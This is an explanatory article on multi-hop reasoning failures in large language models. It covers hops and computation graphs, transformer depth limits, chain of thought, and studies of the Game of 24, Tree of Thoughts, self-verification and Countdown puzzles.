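# Multi-hop reasoning failures in large language models

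## What a hop is and how multi-step tasks are built

Multi-hop reasoning means answering a question through several dependent steps, where the result of one step is the input to the next. Large language models sometimes get such questions wrong even though they can do each step separately. Researchers have built tests for this since at least 2018, using encyclopaedia facts, number puzzles, graphs and long calculations. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the inner workings of these models, defines the closely related term "multi-step reasoning" as drawing a conclusion through intermediate steps, each of which builds on the one before. Mathematical problem solving, code generation and planning all depend on multi-step reasoning.

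### Three tasks solved by hand

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) looks for multi-hop reasoning inside language models using the question "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" A person answers it with two lookups, first finding that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then that his mother is Lula. The second lookup cannot begin until the first has produced a name.

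The next task is to make 24 from 2, 5, 8 and 11, using each number exactly once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One solution computes 11 − 5 = 6 and 8 ÷ 2 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24. A solver can easily start with a correct calculation that makes 24 unreachable. For example, 5 − 2 = 3 leaves 3, 8 and 11. Although 3 × 8 is 24, the 11 remains unused, and no combination of all three numbers gives 24.

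The last task uses a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) connected by arrows (edges). This one has five arrows: A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E, and E to F. The task is to choose the arrow out of A that starts the path to F. The answer is the arrow to C, because C leads to E and then F, while B leads only to D, which has no outgoing arrows.

A *hop* is a step in a task like these, either a lookup or an operation, that uses the result of an earlier step as its input. The first hop instead takes its input from the question. An *intermediate result* is a value the solver must find on the way to the answer, such as Stevie Wonder in the first task, the 6 and the 4 in the second, or node E in the third. In a two-hop factual question, the intermediate result is called the *bridge entity*. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a set of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, used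 the term for Thom Yorke in the question of when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born.

Papers measure path length differently, which matters when comparing their results. The path from A to F has three hops. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of path finding in citation networks, counts the nodes on a path, including both ends, so the same path would have a depth of four.

### Computation graphs

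The dependencies in a longer task can be drawn as a *computation graph*, a diagram in which each node is a value and arrows run to it from the values used to compute it. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gave the definition that many later papers rely on. Given an algorithm and its set of basic operations, every value that appears while the algorithm runs is a node. The *source nodes* are the inputs. Every other node v has parents u₁, …, uⱼ and a value f(u₁, …, uⱼ), where f is one of the basic operations. The *answer node* is the one node with no arrow leading out of it. The arrows never form a loop.

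Multiplying 7 × 49 by the school method uses five basic operations: one-digit multiplication, addition, taking the last digit, taking the carry, and joining digits together. The source nodes are 7, 4 and 9, which give the products 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28. The 63 splits into a last digit, 3, and a carry, 6. Adding the carry to 28 gives 34, which splits into a last digit, 4, and a carry, 3. Joining the final carry, 3, with the last digits 4 and 3 gives the answer node, 343, and brings the graph to eleven nodes.

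A node's layer number is the length of the longest path that reaches it from a source, and the *depth* of the graph is the largest layer number. Here the depth is five (product, carry, sum, last digit, answer). *Width* represents the number of values the solver must keep at the same time. In 7 × 49, this number is highest just after the first carry, when the solver has to keep the 3, the 6 and the 28. Dziri and colleagues formally define width as the most common value of the nodes' shortest distance from a source. This is a distance rather than a count, so it captures the idea only loosely. *Average parallelism* is the number of nodes divided by the depth, here 11 ÷ 5 = 2.2.

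A question's number of hops can differ from its depth. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a set of questions with two to four hops, includes one that asks when the first establishment that McDonaldization is named after opened in the country where Horndean is located. The solver needs to identify McDonald's and England, in either order, before finding the year, 1974, so the question has three hops but a depth of two. Another question is a plain chain of four hops: who brought Louis XVI style to the court (Marie Antoinette), who her mother was (Maria Theresa), where her mother died (Vienna), and when Napoleon occupied that city (1805).

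These measures have two limitations. First, a computation graph describes one algorithm, and a problem may have several. For example, computing 7 × 49 as 7 × 50 − 7 gives 343 through a smaller graph. A model may also use a method that nobody has drawn. Second, depth and width measure the work of carrying out a solution but not of finding it. The graph of the 24 puzzle has four sources, the 6 and the 4 above them, and 24 at the top, so its depth is only two, and it omits the false start with 5 − 2.

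### What a transformer does with a question

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of *layers*. In every layer, a mechanism called *attention* retrieves information from earlier positions in the text, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The top of the stack produces a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a *forward pass*. The reasoning that *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes in these models is, mechanically, a series of forward passes.

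A model uses the same number of layers for easy and hard questions. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation in one pass wider but never deeper. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that this makes dependent steps difficult. Attention is very effective at retrieving something already in the text, but tracking a changing value is harder because each new value depends on the previous one and so must be computed in a higher layer. After enough updates, the network runs out of layers. How soon this happens depends on the task, since some sequences of updates can be reduced to a single simpler one.

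A *chain of thought* gets around this. The model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each token it writes enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) gives a small example. Given 3 + (2 − 1) × 5, a model without a chain must produce 8 immediately, whereas a model with one can write 3 + 1 × 5, then 3 + 5, then 8. Allen-Zhu (2025) notes in *Physics of Language Models* that writing the steps down reduces a task of following k links in a row to single lookups.

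When a model writes no steps, any reasoning has to happen inside the network, which is called *latent reasoning*. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) calls it implicit reasoning and defines it as solving a multi-hop task in a single forward pass. Developers train a *reasoning model*, by contrast, to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well). An experiment by He and colleagues tested how much such models depend on the chain by erasing it just before the answer. Open reasoning models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems. Some loss was inevitable because a finished chain often states the answer outright, but the result does show that little of the solution remains anywhere else.

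### Four demands

A solver can get a multi-hop question wrong by failing to retrieve a fact, carry out a given step, choose the right step, or hold a result until a later step uses it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between knowledge, execution (carrying out the steps of a plan) and planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order). They argue that critics have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason.

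| Task | Retrieving | Carrying out | Choosing | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother of the singer | Two facts from memory | Almost nothing | Nothing: the wording fixes the order | One name |
| 24 from 2, 5, 8, 11 | Basic arithmetic facts | Three easy operations | The main difficulty | Numbers still unused, starts already tried |
| Path from A to F | Nothing from memory: the arrows are in the question | Following one arrow at a time | The arrow out of A | Where each branch has led |
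| 7 × 49 | Multiplication table | Several operations in a set order | Nothing, once the method is known | Up to three values at once |

At this size, the graph task is the easiest of the four. In larger graphs, the choice at A can depend on what lies many arrows ahead, a difficulty known as lookahead.

Test designers can deliberately remove some of the demands of a multi-step task. Sinha and colleagues put a dictionary in the prompt that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. In each turn they give the model one or more of the words, and the model has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The model doesn't have to recall facts or plan, because the prompt contains the numbers and each turn tells it what to look up and add. Allen-Zhu also removes the need to choose a path, by using graphs in which every node has exactly one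 arrow leading out. The model has to name the node k arrows from a starting node without writing anything down along the way.

Holding is the easiest demand to overlook, perhaps because a person with a pencil hardly notices it. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, had models keep seven variables with distinct digits up to date through a long series of operations. Illegal reassignments, in which the model did the step's arithmetic correctly but overwrote a value it should have left alone, made up 69.5% of the failures. The models were older ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, and none was a specialised reasoning model. Models can also fail to use a value they have written down. Mozer and colleagues describe a guessing game in which Google's Gemini 3 Thinking wrote down 42 as its secret number, then answered "lower" when the user guessed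 42. This is one anecdote, and they acknowledge that other models may have been trained against this particular error.

The two-hop question becomes much harder when the model must answer immediately, because it has to identify Stevie Wonder and use that result within the same forward pass. This is *latent composition*, combining two known facts without writing anything down, and a model can fail at it even when it knows both facts.

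### What makes a good test

A multi-hop test is of little use if the model can skip hops. Trivedi and colleagues quantify this using the probability p that a model gets each hop right and the probability r that it can get a hop right without the earlier results. Doing all k hops succeeds with probability at most pᵏ, while skipping to the last hop succeeds with probability up to r, however long the chain, so a good test keeps r below pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and four hops, doing every hop works about 66% of the time, so a model that can guess the last hop 70% of the time does better by ignoring the other three.

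Early tests often failed this condition. One HotpotQA question was meant to make the solver identify Kurt Vonnegut as the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* and then name the satirical novel he was best known for. The accompanying text mentioned only one person best known for a satirical novel, so the solver could skip the first hop. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) sorted a sample of HotpotQA's bridge questions by hand and found that only 27% needed more than one hop. A model can also take a shortcut on factual questions if it has memorised a direct link between the first entity and the last. Checking the written steps as well as the answer helps to expose such cases. In the tests by Chapra and colleagues, 14.5% of correct answers followed an error in the intermediate steps.

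Blind guessing should also score low. The five-arrow graph above is a poor test because a coin toss finds the right arrow half the time. He and colleagues mostly use a task in which the model receives a list of rearrangements of five objects and must give their combined effect. There are sixty possible answers, so a random guess is right less than 2% of the time.

Chapra and colleagues make tasks harder by raising the number of steps from 5 to 50 while keeping the content of each task fixed. The generator in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) separately controls how many operations affect the object in question (one to ten) and how complicated the surrounding story is (six levels). A drop in accuracy can then be traced to longer chains or to more distraction, which a single difficulty scale would mix together. *GraphNIAH* also records two measures, the length of a path and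 the size of the connected part of the network. Size matters most when no path exists, because the model can only establish that by exploring everything within reach.

A cruder method is to combine several tasks into one. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) joins up to four graph problems into one question, and average accuracy for models reasoning in text falls from 33.5% with one problem to 21.0% with four. The paper attributes the drop to longer dependency chains. But it also describes the four parts as independent steps, so accuracy could fall simply because the model has more chances to make a mistake.

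Finally, the instances have to be new to the model. A correct answer to 7 × 49 proves little, because the product may well have appeared in the training data, and Dziri and colleagues had to separate calculation from matching familiar pieces in their multiplication experiments. Random generation mostly solves this problem for numbers and graphs. Facts are harder because the model must already know them for the test to be fair, so only their combination can be new. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* includes, for example, the question of which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Both facts are in any encyclopaedia, but probably few texts mention them together.

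## The Game of 24 and the cost of a wrong first step

The Game of 24 is an arithmetic puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four numbers, such as 2, 5, 8 and 11. Teachers use it with children, and since 2023 researchers have also used it to study how language models search for a solution. The main difficulty is choosing which numbers to combine first.

### Rules, puzzles and scoring

The player receives four whole numbers from 1 to 13, possibly with repeats, and must make 24 with the four basic operations and brackets, using each number exactly once. The rules in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) also allow fractions along the way and forbid joining digits, such as making 12 from 1 and 2. Some games depend on fractions. For example, 7 × (4 − 4 ÷ 7) solves the game 4, 4, 7, 7, and its first move produces 4/7.

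The usual source of puzzles is 4nums.com, a website with 1,362 games sorted from easy to hard by how long people took to solve them. The site covers about three quarters of the 1,820 ways to pick four numbers from 1 to 13 when repeats are allowed. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested models on games 901 to 1,000. They counted a game as solved if the model produced a valid equation that equalled 24 and used each of the four numbers exactly once. The score is the percentage of the 100 games solved.

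These games are harder than most on the site, but people usually solve them. Bud Ecosystem's *Game of 24 Dataset*, a copy of the list with 1,361 entries, gives a human success rate of 80 to 90% for games ranked 900 to 1,100, with typical times of 10 to 15 seconds. For games ranked above 1,100, success rates fall as low as 20% and some times exceed 200 seconds.

### Counting the possibilities

The size of the search space depends on how it is counted. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) arrives at 1,536 by treating a solution as a line of symbols. Four numbers have 4! = 24 orders, and each of the three gaps between them takes one of four operators, so there are 24 × 4³ = 1,536 lines. This count leaves out brackets, which can be placed in five ways and would raise the total to 7,680.

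Another common figure, 1,152, comes from counting moves, each of which replaces two numbers with one result. Four numbers contain six pairs, so the four operators give 24 possible first moves. The three remaining numbers contain three pairs, which give 12 second moves, and the last pair gives 4 final moves. The product is 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152.

This count leaves out the order of the two numbers, although 9 − 4 and 4 − 9 give different results, as do 9 ÷ 4 and 4 ÷ 9. Counting both orders for subtraction and division gives six results per pair, or 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete games. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Hamm and Ajanovic, 2026) defines a move as an ordered pair of numbers and an operator. Under that definition, 4 + 9 and 9 + 4 are also separate moves, so there are 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 complete games.

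Hamm and Ajanovic describe the Game of 24 as a search through *states*, where a state is the collection of numbers still available. Their search trees had 3,698 states on average, which is tiny for a computer. A pruning rule from classical planning, which discards states that contain nothing sufficiently new, could remove 88.2% of them.

### One game, two first moves

Yao and colleagues use the game 4, 9, 10, 13 as an example. One way to start is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. A first move like this, which keeps 24 reachable, is *live*.

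Starting with 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13. The second move can then produce ten different results, and the table shows how the game can end from each one.

| Second move | Numbers left | Every possible final result (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 + 13 = 26 | 10, 26 | 36, 16, −16, 260, 2.6, 0.38 |
| 13 − 13 = 0 | 0, 10 | 10, −10, 0 |
| 13 × 13 = 169 | 10, 169 | 179, 159, −159, 1,690, 16.9, 0.06 |
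| 13 ÷ 13 = 1 | 1, 10 | 11, 9, −9, 10, 0.1 |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 13, 23 | 36, 10, −10, 299, 1.77, 0.57 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 13 | 16, 10, −10, 39, 4.33, 0.23 |
| 10 − 13 = −3 | −3, 13 | 10, 16, −16, −39, −4.33, −0.23 |
| 10 × 13 = 130 | 13, 130 | 143, 117, −117, 1,690, 10, 0.1 |
| 13 ÷ 10 = 1.3 | 1.3, 13 | 14.3, 11.7, −11.7, 16.9, 10, 0.1 |
| 10 ÷ 13 = 0.77 | 0.77, 13 | 13.77, 12.23, −12.23, 10, 16.9, 0.06 |

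No route reaches 24, and the nearest result is 16.9. The move 4 + 9 is therefore *dead*, meaning that the player can no longer win even though two steps remain.

The dead move doesn't look wrong when written out. A model would write the two openings as "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4 4 10)" and "4 + 9 = 13 (left: 10 13 13)". Both are correct, follow the rules, and leave numbers of an ordinary size. After the second, the model can continue with 13 + 13 = 26 and 26 − 10 = 16 without an arithmetic mistake. Someone checking the steps one at a time would find no error until the last line, where the result is 16 instead of 24.

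Dead moves are also common. Of the 36 possible first moves in this game, only seven are live: 13 − 9, 10 − 4, 13 − 10, the same three subtractions reversed, and 9 + 10, which leads to (9 + 10 − 13) × 4. A player choosing at random would make a losing first move about 81% of the time.

### The Tree of Thoughts experiment

Yao and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They first tried two ordinary prompts. The direct prompt showed five example games with their solutions and asked for a solution to a new one. The chain-of-thought prompt also showed three intermediate equations for each example, and the numbers left after each equation. They sampled 100 answers per test game with each prompt and averaged the results. GPT-4 solved 7.3% of games when answering directly and 4.0% with a chain of thought.

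The Tree of Thoughts method puts the model inside a search program that tracks several partial solutions and calls the model for two jobs. In the *propose* step, the model is given the remaining numbers and lists possible next moves. In the *value* step, it labels each resulting state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether the numbers can still reach 24. The prompt encourages the model to try a few quick combinations and to reject states whose numbers are obviously too big or too small. For example, 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, while 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach it. The program runs each evaluation three times to make the result more reliable.

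The program then keeps the *b* most promising states and discards the rest. It repeats this for the second and third equations. This is a form of *breadth-first search*, which advances every surviving candidate by one step before taking any of them further. With *b* = 5, the program can keep a dead state such as 10, 13, 13 and still reach 24 if at least one of the other four is live.

The table gives GPT-4's scores, including four further comparisons by Yao and colleagues. The last column shows whether each method used an outside check on which answers were correct.

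| Method | Games solved | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% | No |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% | No |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0% | No |
| Direct answer, revised up to ten times | 27% | Yes |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | Yes |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% | Yes |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 1 | 45% | No |
| Tree of Thoughts, b = 5 | 74% | No |

With b = 1, the program keeps only one state at each step, so it can't return to an alternative if its choice turns out badly. It still solved 45% of games, compared with 4% for a single chain. Much of the benefit therefore came from listing several moves and judging them before committing to one. Keeping five states added another 29 percentage points.

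The quality of the proposed moves mattered more than the quality of the judgements. The judging model can only choose among the moves proposed, so it can't help if none of them can still lead to 24. When GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, both proposed and judged the moves, Tree of Thoughts solved 19% of games. It solved 31% when GPT-4 judged GPT-3.5's moves, and 64% when GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's moves.

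Tree of Thoughts helped much less on tasks with little to search for. Yao and colleagues tried a simple version on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and GPT-4's score rose from 86% with a chain of thought to 90%. On 100 questions from StrategyQA, where they thought missing knowledge was the main obstacle, the score rose from 82% to 83%.

### Where the chains went wrong

Yao and colleagues also recorded the step at which each chain of thought failed, meaning the first equation that was invalid or made 24 unreachable. About 60% of chains failed at the first equation. In practice, these chains had failed once the model wrote something like "4 + 9", because the rest of the line only works out the sum.

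A language model writes from left to right and can't delete a token. It could in principle write that an approach has failed and start again, but the five examples in the prompt contained only successful solutions, each exactly three equations long, so the format it was copying had no place for a second attempt. Some of the failure may therefore come from the prompt. Chain of thought is also generally poorly suited to this game, since it mainly helps with carrying out steps, and these steps are easy. That may be why it scored slightly below the direct prompt.

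The 60% figure has two limits. First, it leaves out later failures. If 40% of chains could still reach 24 after the first equation and 4% did, then about nine in ten of those chains failed at a later step. Second, a random first move also often makes 24 unreachable. This happens 81% of the time with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. Other games will differ, but GPT-4 may well have been choosing better than chance, though not nearly well enough for a method that allows one attempt.

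*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) uses a simple model to show how quickly dead ends reduce the chance of success for a solver that can't go back. Suppose a task has n steps and each attempt at a step has a one-half chance of leading into a dead end. A solver that can't go back succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. A solver that can return to its last good state needs two attempts per step on average, so it finishes in about 2n attempts. In the Game of 24, which has three steps, the first solver has a one-in-eight chance of success, while the second needs about six attempts. With 20 steps, the first has roughly a one-in-a-million chance, while the second needs about 40 attempts. The calculation assumes that the solver can recognise a dead end, which is difficult with 10, 13, 13.

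### Oracles and costs

The "best of 100" scores count a game as solved if any of the 100 answers is right. This requires an *oracle*, something other than the model that can identify the right answer. For the Game of 24, a short program can do this by evaluating each expression and checking which numbers it uses, but many real problems have no such check. Taking the most common of the 100 answers, which needs no oracle, solved only 9% of games.

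Even with an oracle, repeated attempts helped less than the average score would suggest. If every chain had a 4% chance of success on every game, 100 chains would solve about 98% of games, but they solved 49%. GPT-4 therefore failed all 100 attempts on about half of the games. Its chains must have kept making the same kinds of choices, so more samples added little new.

One hundred chains are a fair comparison with Tree of Thoughts by amount of text generated, with about 6,700 tokens per game against 5,500. Tree of Thoughts still cost more, at $0.74 per game compared with $0.47 for 100 chains and $0.13 for 100 direct answers, because the model had to read more prompt text. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the search at about 70 nodes per game and four model calls per node, and each call needs a prompt.

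The cost table in *Tree of Thoughts* lists 1,400 prompt tokens for the search, which is probably a misprint for about 14,000. The other two methods' costs fit a price of 6 cents per thousand generated tokens and 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens. At those prices, the search's listed cost of $0.74 would pay for about 13,700 prompt tokens on top of the 5,500 generated. The total of about 19,200 matches the figure Azarmehr and colleagues report for Tree of Thoughts.

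A less rigid search can do better with the same model. Azarmehr and colleagues keep every state found so far, pick one at random, strongly favoring those GPT-4 rates as close to a solution, and expand it. They stop as soon as 24 appears. On the same 100 games, GPT-4 solved 81% with an average of 15,300 tokens. However, they ran the search twice per game and counted the game as solved if either run succeeded, while the 74% for Tree of Thoughts comes from a single run.

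### Reasoning models on easier and harder games

Reasoning models cope better with a bad first move, as expected, since their long chains of reasoning can include failed attempts and fresh starts. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *PEA*, tested models on the 100 games where Tree of Thoughts had the lowest success rate. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 2 of them. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 50 when asked directly and 60 when asked to reason step by step. In a preliminary test, o1 used inside Tree of Thoughts solved none of ten games and took about an hour on each.

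Two studies from 2025 compare easier and harder games. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (Rahman, 2025) tested five models on 25 fairly easy games around the start of that year. The list began with games such as 1, 1, 1, 24, which can be solved by multiplying all four numbers. The best model, o1, solved 73%, and none of the others reached 50%. Rahman then gave o1 a harder set of 25. In June 2025, *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) tested three newer reasoning models on both sets and forbade them to use code.

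| Model | Easier games | Harder games |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 73% | 27% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 85% | 22% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86% | 65% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly ahead on the harder games. The other differences in that column are too small to rank the models, since each game counts for four percentage points. The harder set also has only 21 distinct games that are not in the easier set, because three of its games appear twice and another (5, 9, 12, 13) is in both sets.

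The mistakes changed as the models improved. Models without reasoning training often broke the rules by leaving out a number or using one twice, and some gave expressions that didn't equal 24. The reasoning models made these mistakes less often. Their most common error was to answer that a game had no solution, although every game had at least one.

A player can prove that a game is solvable by finding one solution, but proving it impossible means ruling out thousands of sequences of operations, so a model that says "impossible" has usually just stopped looking. The set-up may have encouraged the models to stop early, since they received 25 games in one prompt and weren't told that all of them were solvable. Rahman and Mishra also noticed that after a model had declared one game impossible, it became more likely to say the same about later ones.

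The opposite failure was a chain of reasoning that didn't end. When Rahman tried o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 on the harder games in March 2025, some reasoned at great length until they crashed or gave up. They also seemed to make more mistakes in arithmetic and in using the given numbers as their chains grew. Rahman and Mishra saw the same pattern in June. A long search also gives the model more to keep track of.

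Both studies conclude that language models have a fragile "number sense", the human feel for how numbers relate, and that trial-and-error search is likely to remain difficult for them. There is little evidence that these limits will persist. It comes from a few dozen games, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, two models from the same period, differed by a factor of three on the harder set.

### The game in 2026

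Reasoning models still scored differently on the four-number game in the middle of 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so those scores are little evidence of how they would perform or whether the game can still distinguish between them. At about ten tokens for each of the 3,888 complete games, a model could write out the whole search in roughly 40,000 tokens, which is within the range of current reasoning models, and a sensible search would need far fewer.

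Recent papers use the game mainly to study search methods. Azarmehr and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the model, though it was by then three years old, to compare their algorithm with Tree of Thoughts. Hamm and Ajanovic analysed the puzzle with a conventional search program to see how much of the search tree a planner could skip. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes the four-number game as a common testbed but uses six numbers and a variable target, as in Countdown. This change raises an upper bound on the number of states by a factor of more than 5,400.

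### When the model can write a program

Writing code almost completely removes the problem of the first move. Wang and colleagues asked models for a Python program with three parts: one lists every expression the four numbers can form, one checks whether an expression equals 24, and one runs through the list until it finds a solution. They tested each program on one known game, then ran it on the 100 difficult ones. The programs written by GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1 each solved all 100.

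This raised GPT-4o's score from 2 games to 100 with no change to the model. The programs were also faster. GPT-4o's took 0.1 seconds per game, including a share of the time spent writing it, while o1 without code needed between 57 and 101 seconds. The hard part of the game is choosing a promising move, and the program avoids this by trying every move.

Models could in theory do the same thing in words, but those that Wang and colleagues tested didn't write out long lists in full. GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1 all gave complete answers when asked for every ordering of four or five short strings. Six strings have 720 orderings, of which GPT-4o listed 85%, o1-mini 34% and o1 only 14%. Seven strings have 5,040, and the models listed fewer than 1% of them, giving instructions for generating the orderings instead.

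The prompt told the models to list every expression and check each one, so their perfect scores do not show that they would have thought of this approach themselves. The scores do show that a result on the Game of 24 means very different things with and without code. Rahman and Mishra wanted to measure search by reasoning alone. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 not to write code was enough, but for o3 they had to switch off the coding tool.

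## Proposing, checking and backtracking in number puzzles

To solve a number puzzle by search, a model has to propose moves, judge which resulting positions can still reach the target, and return to an earlier position after a dead end. GPT-4's low scores on the Game of 24 could come from a weakness in any of these steps. To find out which, researchers have given one step at a time to a stronger model or a reliable program and measured how much the score improved.

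### GPT-4 as its own critic

The check on a finished answer is the easiest part to replace. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 the same 100 games as the Tree of Thoughts experiment. GPT-4 proposed an expression and was then asked, in a separate query, whether that expression was correct. If GPT-4 said no, its criticism and all the earlier attempts went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, an algebra program checked the expressions.

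| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 5% |
| GPT-4 criticises its own answers | 3% |
| Program replies "wrong" | 36% |
| Program also gives the value of the wrong expression | 38% |
| Same question up to 15 times, program picks out a correct answer | 28% |
| Same question up to 25 times, program picks out a correct answer | 42% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% |

GPT-4 judged 4,100 proposed expressions with 87% accuracy, accepting 10.4% of the wrong ones and rejecting 20.7% of the correct ones. But nearly all of its own proposals were wrong. Among 100 first proposals, about 5 are correct and GPT-4 accepts 4 of them, but it also accepts about 10 of the 95 wrong ones. More rounds increase the chance that it accepts a wrong proposal. If it has a 10.4% chance of accepting each one, it will accept at least one of 15 wrong proposals about 80% of the time.

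Some of GPT-4's mistakes weren't arithmetical. On a set of expressions that all equaled 24, it calculated the value correctly for 81.6% but judged only 79.1% to be correct.

Telling the model only that its answer was "wrong" worked about as well as telling it the expression's actual value. Repeating the question with no record of past failures also achieved most of the gain and kept the prompts short. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from having many guesses and a reliable checker. Seeing past failures may have helped a little (36%, versus 28% without them), but with 100 games a gap of that size could be chance.

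Self-criticism raised GPT-4's score from 40% to 55% in Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, but lowered it from 16% to 2% in graph colouring. In a separate test of its ability to check graph colourings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct ones. These results come from a 2023 model without reasoning training, so they are weak evidence about current models.

Even with a perfect checker, 58 of the 100 games remained unsolved after 25 attempts because GPT-4 never proposed a correct answer.

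### Better moves or better judgement

Judging an unfinished position requires looking ahead, so it is harder than checking a finished expression, which takes only arithmetic. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* tested this judgement by giving the two jobs in a Tree of Thoughts search to open models of different sizes. The table shows the percentage of games solved, with model sizes in billions of parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

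| | 2B model judges | 8B model judges | 70B model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model proposes | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 70B model proposes | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

Replacing the small proposer with the large one multiplied the score by 18 with the 70B judge, but replacing the 8B judge with the 70B judge added almost nothing. The study concludes that larger models do better because their proposals are better, which agrees with the earlier finding from pairing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

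The judge still has to be competent. With the 70B proposer, replacing the 2B judge with the 8B one tripled the score, a gain of almost 23 percentage points, although the study's text puts the gain from a better judge at no more than 13%. Better judgement seems to help only up to a threshold, which the 8B model had already passed.

The study also measured the share of proposed moves that left 24 reachable. For all three proposers in this test, that share was below 25% at each of the first two steps. At the third step, with only two numbers left, even the smallest proposer reached 78%. The models then had to combine their three equations into one expression. The smaller ones often copied an example from the prompt instead, so part of their low score came from this last step rather than from search.

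### Countdown

Most later work on search uses a more general puzzle named after *Countdown*, a British television programme on air since 1982. *(The Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015) describes the programme's numbers round, in which contestants receive six numbers drawn from a set of 24 (1 to 10 twice each, and 25, 50, 75 and 100 once each) and combine them with the four basic operations to reach a three-digit target. Research versions often use four numbers and a target between 10 and 100, and many require every number to be used, unlike the television game. Under these rules, the Game of 24 is the special case in which the target is always 24.

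The search grows quickly with each extra number. With k numbers left, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs with six possible results each, or 3k(k − 1) possible moves. Four numbers therefore allow 36 × 18 × 6 sequences of moves, and six numbers allow 90 × 60 times as many.

| Numbers at the start | Complete games | Positions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,888 | 4,573 |
| 5 | 233,280 | 274,381 |
| 6 | 20,995,200 | 24,694,291 |

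At ten tokens per game, a model would need about 210 million tokens to write out every six-number game, compared with 40,000 for every four-number game. It therefore has to choose which six-number games to try, while an ordinary program can still try them all.

In *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025) classify Countdown with any number of inputs as *NP-complete*, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and that a fast method for finding solutions would also give one for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a fast method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size.

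The classification concerns the hardest puzzles as the number of inputs grows without limit. It implies nothing about puzzles with six numbers, which never involve more than 24.7 million positions, and it can't explain why a language model fails at one.

Larger puzzles are not always harder. Katz and colleagues ran two program-based solvers on puzzles of many sizes and found that the puzzles became hard at around 8 numbers and easy again at around 20. They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that a large set of numbers can reach the same target in many ways, and the solver needs only one. Lacasa and Luque (2012), in *Phase transition in the Countdown problem*, had already found that the probability of winning changes at a threshold as the set of numbers grows.

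Countdown also provides an endless supply of puzzles that no model has been trained on. Katz and colleagues ran Tree of Thoughts with three general models (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) on the familiar 100 games and on newly generated Countdown puzzles with four numbers. The share solved within five tries fell from 90% to 40% for Llama, from 83% to 28% for Qwen and from 77% to 20% for DeepSeek. They suspect that the old games were in the models' training data, because the games come from a public website. That is plausible, but 24 is also an unusually convenient target (4 × 6, 3 × 8 or 2 × 12), so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

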